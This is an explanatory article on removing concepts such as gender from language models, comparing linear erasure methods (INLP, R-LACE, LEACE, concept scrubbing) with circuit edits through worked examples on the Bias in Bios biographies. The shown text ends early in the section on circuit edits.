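# Circuit edits compared with linear erasure for removing concepts from language models

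## What it means to remove a concept from a language model

Concept removal, or concept erasure, means editing a trained language model so that it no longer represents, or no longer uses, some attribute of the text it processes. The attribute can be anything that someone can label, such as the gender of the person described, the part of speech of a word, or the truth of a statement. Developers remove concepts to make a model's decisions fairer. Researchers also remove them and measure what changes, to learn what the model depends on. One method, linear erasure, transforms the vectors inside the model so that no linear classifier can recover the concept from them. Another, circuit editing, finds the few components that carry the concept to the model's output and disables them.

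Whether either method works depends on what "remove" means. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov et al., 2019) gives a hypothetical biography that opens "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse" and goes on to describe her degree and her experience with surgery patients and diabetes. A classifier has to name her occupation with the opening sentence hidden. The words "She" and "Nancy" in the rest of the text reveal her gender, which is irrelevant to the right answer. If a recruiter wants gender removed from the model that processes this text, that could mean that nothing inside the model should reveal that Nancy Lee is a woman, only that the answer "nurse" should not depend on her gender, or that the model should become unable to refer to her as "she".

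### The biographies

Much of the evidence on removing gender comes from a dataset that De-Arteaga and colleagues built for this task. They collected 397,340 English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The biographies cover 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors down to 1,406 rappers, and their median length is 72 tokens (words or pieces of words). The occupation label comes from the opening sentence, and the gender label comes from the pronouns. The gender label is binary, and De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that it erases people who fit neither category.

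Their results also show why someone would want to remove gender. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. A simple classifier based on which words occur recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones, so women made up 11.6% of the surgeons it correctly identified. A recruiter who relied on it would see a smaller share of women than there is in the profession.

Deleting explicit mentions of gender from a text leaves other clues to it. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs", then trained new classifiers to guess gender from what remained, on a sample with equal numbers of men and women in every occupation. These still guessed correctly 65.5% to 68.2% of the time, against 50% by chance, helped by words such as "husband", "mother" and "women". Too many words correlate with gender to delete them all. The occupation is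 itself a clue, and *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) reports 62% accuracy at predicting gender from occupation in this dataset. So no edit can remove every statistical trace of gender and leave the occupation fully intact.

### Layers, activations, probes and features

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, turns each token into a vector of numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A token's vector at a given layer is called an activation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each token's path through the stack as a residual stream, a running sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer takes its input from this sum and adds its output back, where it stays unless a later layer cancels it. Each layer contains attention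 heads, which copy information from one token's stream to another's, and a block of neurons that works on each token separately. In Nancy Lee's biography, an attention head can copy gender from "She" to the token whose activation the occupation classifier takes as input.

A probe is a classifier that researchers train to predict a concept from a model's activations, without changing the model. A linear probe does this with a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, which measures how far the activation extends in one direction. If a probe does much better than always guessing the same gender when it predicts the gender of people in biographies it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about gender in a form that such a probe can extract.

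Components are harder to label. A single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, so researchers often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to break activations into more recognisable pieces. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write an activation $\mathbf{x}$ as

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x}).$$

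Each $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a direction from a large learned dictionary, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is its strength on the current input, which is zero for most directions. The vector $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$ is the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. A feature is a direction together with its strength. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, Marks and colleagues found features that promote female-associated language in biographies of women. The error term $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$ made up between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations, and an edit that changes only features leaves it in place.

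Ablating a neuron or a feature means switching it off. Zero ablation sets its strength to zero, which for a feature means subtracting $f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i$ from the activation and running the remaining layers on the result. Mean ablation sets the strength to its average over many inputs, which keeps its usual level and removes only the information it carries about how Nancy Lee's biography differs from other people's.

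### Contained, used, or within the model's ability

The recruiter's request could mean three things. The first is that the model's activations no longer contain information about gender. The second is that the model no longer uses gender for a given task, in this case naming the occupation. The third, and most drastic, is that the model can no longer produce or understand gender at all.

A model cannot use a concept if its inputs and activations carry no information about it, as Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) point out in *LEACE*, the paper that introduced the linear eraser of that name. Actual tests are weaker, since each covers one class of probe at particular places in the model. Suppose someone erases gender from the classifier's token halfway through the layers. Probes on that activation drop to chance, but the streams of "She" and "Nancy" still hold the information,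 and an attention head in the next layer can copy it back. The classifier could then still use gender, even though the test had found it absent. Even at the place tested, a concept that probes barely detect may still affect the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in vision transformers that count objects in images, replacing the activations of certain tokens in the middle layers changed the predicted count, although probes recovered little about the count from those tokens.

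The opposite case, where the model encodes gender but does not use it, is better documented. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) trained the language model RoBERTa to predict occupations on Bias in Bios. They measured bias as the correlation, across occupations, between the share of women in an occupation and the classifier's advantage for women in it. After ordinary training, the correlation was 0.76. When they discarded biographies until each occupation had as many men as women, it fell to 0.32, yet a probe could extract gender from the activations almost as easily as before. They then froze the language model and retrained only the final classification layer on the original, unbalanced data, which raised the correlation to 0.70. For Nancy Lee, this means that a classifier can stop depending on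 "She" while the layer below still contains the information, which a new classifier built on the same model could use.

The same gap appears for concepts other than gender. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, a model that predicts words from their context. A probe on its final layer detected the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for a constant guess. Removing that information linearly left word-prediction accuracy unchanged at 94% when BERT could see the target word, and lowered it by less than one point when the word was hidden, as in training. Removing the part of speech cut accuracy from 94% to 62% with the word visible. Across the six properties they examined, probe accuracy did not track importance to the task. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that a probe can detect nesting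 depth in transformers trained on balanced brackets, but ablating the directions the probe relies on has almost no effect on their behaviour.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured how much the directions that a truth probe reads overlap with those that affect the model's answer within the same activation. They tested Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, under instructions to answer deceptively. They ranked SAE features by their alignment with the probe, and again by how sensitively the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Ablating shared features flipped the answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were ablated. Ablating the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. Part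 of this gap arises because the probe ranking used only each feature's direction. Ablating features chosen by both direction and how strongly they fire flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for features chosen by direction alone.

This result covers one concept at one layer, so the 12% figure should not be assumed to hold for gender. It still matters for comparing the two methods, because linear erasure targets what a probe can extract, while a circuit edit targets what affects the output. Either method can therefore meet its own standard and fail the other's.

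A language model's ability to use a concept is also separate from whether a classifier relies on that concept or a probe can detect it. An occupation classifier may make no use of gender while the underlying language model still continues the biography with "she" and "her" and resolves those pronouns to Nancy Lee. Conversely, ablating the neurons in the last layers that raise the probability of "she" would make the model produce the pronoun less often, but a probe on the earlier layers would detect gender as well as before.

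### Factual and stereotypical gender

Few people who want a fair classifier want a model that cannot use pronouns, so they need to distinguish factual gender, which is part of a word's meaning, from stereotypical gender, which rests on social association. In an example from *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026), "she" follows from the meaning of "sister" after "The sister is nice, isn't", but a model that prefers "she" after "The nurse is nice, isn't" is applying a stereotype. In Nancy Lee's biography, the pronoun is factual, and her first name is also treated as factual by the usual convention of this research. Inferring from "patient support" that she is a woman would be applying a stereotype.

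Stereotypical and factual gender information are hard to separate inside a model. Veloso and Schütze set to zero the 50 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that contributed most to stereotypical gender predictions. The average probability of the stereotypical word fell from 68% to 47%, as intended, but the average probability of the correct word in factual sentences also fell, from 91% to 80%. The Bias in Bios label does not separate the two either. It records whether the pronouns are female or male, and a probe trained on it will use any cue that helps, whether that is "She", "husband" or the vocabulary of nursing. An eraser fitted to the label targets all of these cues together.

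### Completeness, collateral damage and relearning

Edits can be compared on three measures. Completeness is the degree to which probes of a given class fail to recover the concept after the edit. For example, erasure is complete for linear probes if none of them predicts the concept better than a constant guess. Collateral damage is the loss of anything other than the concept, whether information in the activations or an ability such as predicting the next word. Relearning is the return of the concept when someone trains the edited model further.

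Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, turned completeness and the avoidance of damage into scores between 0 and 1. They train fresh probes, independent of the edit, and compare the probabilities these give before and after. For a concept with $k$ values, the completeness of a removal is

$$c = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(\hat{P}, U),$$

where $\hat{P}$ is the probe's distribution after the edit, $U$ gives every value equal probability, and $\delta$ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences. If a probe still gives Nancy Lee a 90% chance of being a woman, $\delta$ is 0.4 and completeness is 0.2. At 55% it is 0.9. Equal probabilities suit experiments on what a model uses; where removal is itself the goal, Canby and colleagues consider the overall share of each label the better target.

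Their measure of harmlessness, selectivity, applies the same comparison to a concept that the edit should have left alone:

$$s = 1 - \frac{\delta(\hat{P}', P')}{m}.$$

Here $P'$ and $\hat{P}'$ are a probe's distributions for that other concept before and after the edit, and $m$ is the largest possible shift from $P'$.

Showing that an edit is precise requires both scores, because an edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity and one that replaces every activation with the same constant has perfect completeness. Canby and colleagues therefore combine the two in a harmonic mean, $2cs/(c+s)$, which is low when either score is low. Doing nothing to a model that clearly encodes gender scores 0. If total deletion takes a probe for 28 occupations from certainty to equal probabilities for all of them, selectivity is 1/28 and the combined score is about 0.07. But if the other concept has only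 two values, selectivity after total deletion is one half and the combined score is two thirds, so an edit that destroys the model can still score fairly well.

Canby and colleagues also found a trade-off between the scores in less extreme cases. It appeared in every intervention they tested on BERT, with the grammatical number of a sentence's subject as the concept. No method was reliable at every layer, and the two linear removal methods they tried, both older than LEACE, did far worse than methods that overwrite "singular" with "plural". *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same scores to Pythia-70M and to a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

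Selectivity can be measured only for concepts that have a trained probe, so the model's behaviour needs a separate check. Elazar and colleagues compared each removal with deleting the same number of random directions. Their method deleted 738 of 768 dimensions to remove grammatical relations between words from BERT's activations, and word prediction accuracy fell from 94% to 7%. Deleting 738 random directions lowered it to 12%, so nearly all of the drop could have come from the number of dimensions deleted rather than the concept removed.

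Papers on circuits use "completeness" in a different sense. A circuit is a subgraph of a model's components and connections that accounts for most of one behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small and uses completeness as one criterion for judging it. A circuit is complete in this sense if it includes every component the model uses for the behaviour (*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, 2024). Marks and colleagues test this by ablating the whole circuit and measuring how much of the behaviour remains, ideally none. A circuit can pass that test while a probe still recovers gender from every layer, so a complete circuit is not evidence of complete erasure.

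A concept that reappears after an edit has not necessarily been relearned. When Orgad and colleagues refitted the classification layer, the bias returned, but the language model beneath it was frozen, so the gender information must have been there all along. Relearning in the strict sense requires further training of the edited model's own weights, which may rebuild a concept that the edit did remove, possibly in a different form. Belrose and colleagues left open whether a network trained with linear erasure in place would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly, where no linear probe would find it.

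## How linear erasure works and what it guarantees

Linear erasure only has to prevent linear probes from detecting a concept. This narrower problem has an exact solution, a short formula called LEACE, published in 2023. Two earlier methods, INLP and R-LACE, were approximate.

A small example shows how they differ. Suppose activations have only two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and half of the biographies describe women. The mean activation is $(0.8, 0)$ for women and $(-0.8, 0)$ for men. Across all biographies the covariance matrix is

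$$\mathbf{C} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

so $x_1$ has variance 2, $x_2$ has variance 1, and the two tend to rise and fall together. If the label $z$ is 1 for women and −1 for men, the covariance of the activations with the label is $\mathbf{s} = (0.8, 0)$.

Only $x_1$ differs between women and men on average, but the best linear probe uses both coordinates. The least-squares probe has weights $\mathbf{C}^{-1}\mathbf{s} = (0.8, -0.8)$, so it computes $0.8(x_1 - x_2)$. Subtracting $x_2$ cancels much of the variation in $x_1$ that is unrelated to gender.

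### Iterative nullspace projection

Early methods for removing gender from word vectors relied on a direction that a person had picked, such as the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, learned the directions from labelled data instead. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), starts by training a linear probe to predict the concept. It then deletes from every activation the part that lies along the probe's weight vector $\mathbf{w}$, which makes that probe useless. Then it trains a new probe on what remains, and so on until no new probe beats guessing the most common label. For a concept with two values, each round multiplies the activations by

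$$\mathbf{P} = \mathbf{I} - \frac{\mathbf{w}\mathbf{w}^\top}{\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{w}}.$$

This is an orthogonal projection, which moves each activation to the nearest point where the probe's weighted sum is zero. These points form the probe's nullspace, hence the name.

One round is often not enough. In the example, the first least-squares probe points along $(1, -1)$. Projecting that direction out turns both coordinates into $(x_1 + x_2)/2$. The class means are now $(0.4, 0.4)$ and $(-0.4, -0.4)$, so a new probe can still predict gender. It explains 13% of the variance in the label, compared with 64% for the first. Projecting out the second probe's direction erases gender along with everything else, because the example has only two dimensions.

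A probe's direction does not match the difference between the class means, because a good probe also puts weight on features that merely correlate with the concept or help to cancel noise. INLP therefore deletes part of those features too. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports that trained probes put weight on other features even in a set-up designed to favour the concept's own features.

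INLP nonetheless worked on its first test, GloVe word vectors, an older kind of representation with one fixed vector per word. Before erasure, a linear classifier perfectly separated strongly male-associated words from strongly female-associated ones. After 35 rounds of INLP, a linear classifier reached only 49.3% accuracy, although a small neural network still reached 85%. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions in the vectors.

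The number of rounds does not support that conclusion. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proves that the count can change under an invertible change of coordinates, which neither adds nor removes information. In the example, if the activations are first rescaled so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the least-squares probe points along the difference in class means, and INLP finishes in one round instead of two.

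### An adversarial game over projections

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, replaced the repeated rounds with one optimisation problem, a game between two players. One player picks a linear predictor $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ that predicts the concept as well as possible. The other picks an orthogonal projection that deletes $k$ directions and makes the prediction as bad as possible:

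$$\min_{\boldsymbol{\theta}} \; \max_{\mathbf{P} \in \mathcal{P}_k} \; \sum_n \ell\big(y_n,\, g^{-1}(\boldsymbol{\theta}^\top \mathbf{P}\mathbf{x}_n)\big).$$

Here $y_n$ is the label of activation $\mathbf{x}_n$, $\ell$ is the loss, and $g^{-1}$ converts the linear score into a prediction, such as a probability. The set $\mathcal{P}_k$ contains the orthogonal projections that delete $k$ directions. INLP optimizes only the predictor. It finds the best predictor and deletes its direction, without searching for the projection that would most increase the loss of every predictor.

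For least-squares prediction, the exact solution to the game is to delete the direction of the covariance between activations and label. In the example, that direction is $\mathbf{s}$, so $(x_1, x_2)$ becomes $(0, x_2)$. Women and men then both average $(0, 0)$, a result that INLP needed to delete two directions to achieve. Ravfogel and colleagues used this solution to prove that INLP does not always find the smallest set of directions to delete.

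They found no such formula for the logistic probes usually trained on a concept like gender. The average of two projections is usually not a projection, so the set $\mathcal{P}_k$ is not convex and is hard to search. Their algorithm, R-LACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure), instead searches a larger convex set, which contains all symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to a fixed number. It alternates gradient steps on the predictor and the projection matrix, and moves the matrix back into this set after each update to the matrix. The user must choose $k$, ideally the smallest value that leaves the predictor no better than chance.

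Mean Projection, a simpler method from the same year, removes the component of each vector along the line joining the two class means. This line has the same direction as $\mathbf{s}$, so in the example Mean Projection also sends $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(0, x_2)$. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one such projection on word vectors hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less.

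### Linear guardedness

None of this work had established exactly when erasure completely hides a concept from linear probes. The INLP paper called a set of activations linearly guarded if no linear classifier could predict the concept from them better than by guessing the most common label. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) restated the idea in terms of information. Under its definition, activations guard a concept if the best predictor in a given family gains less than some small amount $\varepsilon$ of information about the concept over a predictor that ignores the activations.

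In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues define activations as linearly guarding a concept if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor $\eta(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{b} + \mathbf{A}\mathbf{x}$ has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. Most probes are trained to minimise squared error or cross-entropy, which are both convex.

Their central theorem is that activations linearly guard a concept exactly when every class has the same mean activation. That is the same as zero covariance between the activations and the labels. If $z_j$ is 1 for members of class $j$ and 0 for everyone else, then for each coordinate $i$

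$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, z_j) = \Pr(z_j = 1)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[x_i \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[x_i]\big),$$

which is zero exactly when the class mean equals the overall mean.

One direction of the proof is short. Suppose every class has the same mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}$, and take any linear predictor $\eta$ and any convex loss $\mathcal{L}$. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function's value at the average. Within each class, this gives

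$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\eta(\mathbf{x}), z)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathcal{L}(\mathbb{E}[\eta(\mathbf{x}) \mid z],\, z)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{b} + \mathbf{A}\,\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x} \mid z],\, z)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{b} + \mathbf{A}\boldsymbol{\mu},\, z)\big].$$

The first equality holds because $\eta$ is linear, and the second because the class means are equal. The last expression is the expected loss of a predictor that ignores the activation and always outputs $\mathbf{b} + \mathbf{A}\boldsymbol{\mu}$. So for every linear predictor, some constant predictor does at least as well.

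Conversely, if the means are unequal, some linear predictor does better than the best constant guess. Suppose a concept has values 0 and 1, and a share $p$ of the examples have the value 1. Under cross-entropy, the best constant guess is the probability $p$. At that guess, the gradient of the loss with respect to the probe's weights is $p\,\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}] - \mathbb{E}[z\mathbf{x}]$, which is minus the covariance between activation and label. Unequal means make this covariance nonzero, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss.

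The theorem does not cover accuracy, because accuracy does not correspond to a convex loss. Suppose that after erasure one coordinate equals 1 for 90% of women and −9 for the rest, and −1 for 90% of men and 9 for the rest. Both means are zero, so a probe trained with cross-entropy learns to predict a constant. Yet a threshold at zero would classify 90% of people correctly. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that when the class means are equal, a linear score can still have an AUROC other than 0.5, the value for guessing. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other.

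### The least-squares eraser

If an eraser maps $\mathbf{x}$ to $\mathbf{P}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}$, the covariance between its output and a two-valued label is $\mathbf{P}\mathbf{s}$. By the theorem, the eraser therefore guards the concept exactly when $\mathbf{P}\mathbf{s} = \mathbf{0}$. Many erasers satisfy this condition, because it determines what $\mathbf{P}$ must delete but not where $\mathbf{P}$ sends everything else.

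Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) is the one that changes the activations least in mean squared distance. Its formula is

$$r(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{W}^{+}\,\mathbf{P}_{\mathbf{W}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}}\,\mathbf{W}(\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu}),$$

where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the overall mean and $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ is the covariance between activations and labels, with one column per class. The matrix $\mathbf{W} = \mathbf{C}^{-1/2}$ whitens the activations, which means that it makes their coordinates uncorrelated with variance 1, and $\mathbf{W}^{+}$ reverses this. $\mathbf{P}_{\mathbf{W}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}}$ is the orthogonal projection onto the directions that correlate with the labels after whitening. Belrose and colleagues prove that the same eraser stays optimal if the squared distance weights some directions more than others.

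The calculation has three steps, applied here to the activation $(2, 0.5)$ from the example. The overall mean is zero, so there is nothing to subtract first.

1. Whiten. The matrix $\mathbf{W}$ is $\frac{1}{\sqrt{5}}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$, and it sends $(2, 0.5)$ to about $(1.57, -0.22)$. The class means now differ along $(2, -1)$.
2. Project. Deleting the part of the activation that lies along $(2, -1)$ leaves about $(0.22, 0.45)$.
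3. Unwhiten. Reversing the first step gives $(0.5, 0.5)$.

For a concept with two values, the three steps combine into a single matrix,

$$\mathbf{P} = \mathbf{I} - \frac{\mathbf{s}\,(\mathbf{C}^{-1}\mathbf{s})^\top}{\mathbf{s}^\top \mathbf{C}^{-1}\mathbf{s}}.$$

The vector $\mathbf{C}^{-1}\mathbf{s}$ is the least-squares probe. LEACE measures the concept with that probe, then subtracts what it measures along $\mathbf{s}$, the line between the class means. INLP uses the probe's direction both to measure and to subtract, while Mean Projection uses $\mathbf{s}$ for both. In the example the formula gives

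$$\mathbf{P} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

so LEACE sends $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_2, x_2)$. The mean squared change is $\mathbb{E}[(x_1 - x_2)^2] = 2 + 1 - 2 = 1$. The orthogonal projection to $(0, x_2)$ costs $\mathbb{E}[x_1^2] = 2$.

| Method, with a least-squares probe | $(x_1, x_2)$ becomes | Mean squared change | Do the class means still differ? |
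|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | $\left(\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}, \frac{x_1+x_2}{2}\right)$ | 0.5 | Yes |
| INLP, two rounds | $(0, 0)$ | 3 | No |
| Adversarial game or Mean Projection | $(0, x_2)$ | 2 | No |
| LEACE | $(x_2, x_2)$ | 1 | No |

Both erasers change only $x_1$. The orthogonal projection sets it to zero, while LEACE sets it to the best linear estimate from $x_2$, so LEACE changes the activations less on average. Since $x_2$ has the same mean for women and men, the estimate adds no linear information about gender. A projection of this kind, which moves points at a slant to the line they land on, is called oblique.

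The oblique projection keeps more of the original activation but, in this example, no more information, because only $x_2$ survives either way and LEACE's output contains it twice. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) prove a general version of this in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. If two projections delete the same directions, a linear classifier retrained without regularisation makes the same predictions from either output. The choice of projection matters when the later layers stay frozen, as they usually do in a language model, because those layers were trained on activations in which $x_1$ rises with $x_2$. Holstege and colleagues also propose SPLICE, a variant of LEACE that exactly preserves the covariance between the activations and a chosen task label, such as occupation.

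LEACE also deletes few directions, only one for a concept with two values and at most $k - 1$ for a concept with $k$ values. Belrose and colleagues compared it with INLP on BERT, using 18 part-of-speech tags such as "noun" and "verb" as the concept. LEACE needed to delete only 17 of the 768 dimensions, whereas INLP deleted 360 in 20 rounds and a probe could still predict the tags more accurately than by always guessing the most common one.

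The difference also changed what the experiment appeared to show about BERT. The experiment erased part-of-speech tags from one layer at a time and measured how well BERT then predicted words. The largest drop came at layer 11 with LEACE but at layer 6 with INLP. Because INLP deletes nearly half of the dimensions, it is hard to attribute the damage to the loss of part of speech. The amnesic probing experiments by Elazar and colleagues also used INLP and have the same weakness.

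### Erasing a concept at every layer

Linearly erasing a concept at one layer may have little lasting effect. Later layers are nonlinear, so they can make information linearly recoverable even if no linear probe could recover it before. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports such a case in a transformer that processes galaxy images and brightness measurements. After a galaxy's spatial extent was linearly erased at the first block, a linear probe could predict it again after the next attention step, with an $R^2$ of 0.909, compared with 0.912 in the unedited model.

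Belrose and colleagues therefore propose concept scrubbing, which puts an eraser at every layer. The procedure is:

1. Run labelled text through the model's embedding step and collect the activations that enter the first layer.
2. Fit a LEACE eraser to these activations and apply it to them.
3. Run the layer on the erased activations to obtain the inputs to the next layer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every layer has an eraser.

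The fits must run in this order because each eraser changes the activations at every later layer. A second-layer eraser fitted to the unedited model would delete the direction in which that model's class means differ at that layer. But with the first layer's eraser also active, the second-layer means would differ along some other direction, and part of that difference could survive.

INLP is too destructive to use at every layer of a transformer, because deleting dozens of directions or more at each one reduces the output to gibberish. LEACE deletes few directions and needs only running means and covariances, which avoids storing every activation. Belrose and colleagues used about four million tokens per model to scrub part of speech from LLaMA and Pythia, two families of open language models. Scrubbing hurt the models' text predictions far more than deleting random directions did.

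Unlike an orthogonal projection, LEACE can also make activations longer. In the example, it sends $(0, 1)$ to $(1, 1)$. At some layers of some models, this growth compounded until the output was no longer a valid number. Whenever an eraser would increase the total variance, Belrose and colleagues blend it with the orthogonal projection that deletes the same directions. The blend still guards the concept because both matrices, and therefore any weighted average of them, send $\mathbf{s}$ to zero.

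Other researchers have applied scrubbing to different models and concepts. *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (2024) uses it to remove information about the speaker's gender from speech recognition models. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) removes syntax from models trained for translation and for converting sentences into logical form. It checks the removal with linear probes on the encoder's last layer and reports that word-by-word translation, which needs no syntax, got only slightly worse.

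### Requirements and limits of the guarantee

Fitting an eraser requires activations with concept labels, but the fitted eraser is a fixed formula, so it can run on unlabelled text. It removes whatever the labels track. Belrose and colleagues, for example, took their part-of-speech tags from an automatic tagger, so the erased concept included the tagger's mistakes.

If the eraser also has the label when it runs, it can make a smaller edit. In the example, subtracting $(0.8, 0)$ from every woman's activation and adding it to every man's makes the means equal with a mean squared change of 0.64 instead of 1. The recruiter would have to know Nancy Lee's gender to apply this edit.

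The guarantee applies to the data used to calculate the means and covariances in the formula. He and colleagues point out that a probe trained to convergence on that data with a loss such as cross-entropy must output a constant. Its failure there is therefore no evidence that a probe would fail on new text, where the true class means differ slightly from the estimates and a probe can use the difference.

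The gap can be large when labelled examples are few. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, fitted erasers to 120 examples for each of seven behaviours, such as sycophancy and humour, in three language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They then trained new probes and tested them on held-out examples. The probes' average accuracy fell from 89% to 66% after LEACE and to 67% after INLP removed 20 directions, compared with 50% for chance.

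Jin and colleagues measured how the gap shrinks with more data. In 1,024 dimensions, an eraser that deletes one direction left an AUROC of 0.881 on independent data when estimated from 100 examples, 0.754 from 1,000, and 0.572 from 8,000. An eraser computed from the true distribution left 0.499, so the remaining signal came from estimation error, not a fault in the theorem.

Guardedness is also a property of the whole dataset, and it can fail within a subgroup. Take a dataset of only nurses and surgeons, in which a larger share of the women than of the men are nurses. Call the difference between those shares $\beta$. Suppose that within each occupation women and men have the same mean activation, $\mathbf{m}_N$ for nurses and $\mathbf{m}_S$ for surgeons. The overall means for women and men then differ by

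$$\beta\,(\mathbf{m}_N - \mathbf{m}_S).$$

When gender is associated with occupation, an eraser that makes the overall means for men and women equal must either make nurses and surgeons linearly indistinguishable or leave a gender difference within at least one occupation. He and colleagues prove this for any two associated binary labels. They tested LEACE on four vision models with 85 pairs of face attributes, using one attribute in each pair as the task label and trying to erase the other. In every model, the attribute they tried to erase was still detectable among images with the same task label.

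Two remedies instead make the mean representations of men and women equal within each occupation. In the INLP paper, Ravfogel and colleagues train each round's probe on biographies from one randomly chosen profession. A version of LEACE derived by He and colleagues removes the difference in means within every task class, which requires examples labelled for both the task and the concept. With either remedy, someone can still guess a person's gender from their occupation.

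The theorem does not cover nonlinear probes. If women's and men's activations have the same mean but women's are more spread out, a probe that measures distance from the mean can tell them apart. Researchers have tried to hide concepts from nonlinear probes with kernel methods, which first map activations into a space with many more dimensions. An eraser fitted with one kernel did not protect well against probes that used another. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no eraser can hide a concept from every nonlinear probe without destroying other information, unless its designer knows in detail how the data were generated.

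An ordinary classifier on top of guarded activations can still reveal the erased concept, because it picks the highest of several linear scores, and that step is nonlinear. Suppose the activations form four clusters, one in each quadrant of the plane, with women in the upper right and lower left and men in the other two. The means for women and men are equal, so a linear probe trained with a convex loss to predict gender gains nothing from the activations. But a classifier with four output classes can assign one class to each quadrant, and its output then reveals gender exactly. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that this leak can occur with several output classes, and that under certain assumptions it cannot occur with two. The two-class result does not cover an occupation classifier for Bias in Bios, which has 28 classes.

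Finally, the guarantee applies only while the model's weights stay as they were when the eraser was fitted. Further training of the layers below the eraser can move the class means in a direction the eraser does not delete. If training moved the means in the example to $(0.8, 0.3)$ and $(-0.8, -0.3)$, the old eraser would send them to $(0.3, 0.3)$ and $(-0.3, -0.3)$, and a linear probe could detect gender again.

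## How a circuit edit works and what it assumes

A circuit edit starts from the model's output, whereas linear erasure starts from labels and activations. To make a circuit edit, a researcher measures how much each component contributes to the output, selects the components that contribute most, decides which of those carry the unwanted concept, and switches them off. A theorem guarantees the result of linear erasure against every linear probe, but no theorem guarantees the result of a circuit edit. Whether the edit works depends on how the model uses the concept and on whether the measurements found the right components.

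### The effect of one component

To measure what a component does, researchers overwrite its activation, let the remaining layers run as usual, and record how the output changes. The new value often comes from a second input. For Nancy Lee's biography, the second input could be the same text with "He" and a man's name. Marks and colleagues write the indirect effect of a component as

$$\mathrm{IE}(m; a) = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

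Here $m$ is a number that summarises the output, such as the log-odds of "nurse" over "professor". The component has activation $a_{\text{clean}}$ on the original input and $a_{\text{patch}}$ on the altered one, and "do" means overwriting the component's activation. Without an altered input, $a_{\text{patch}}$ can be zero, and the indirect effect is then the effect of zero ablation.

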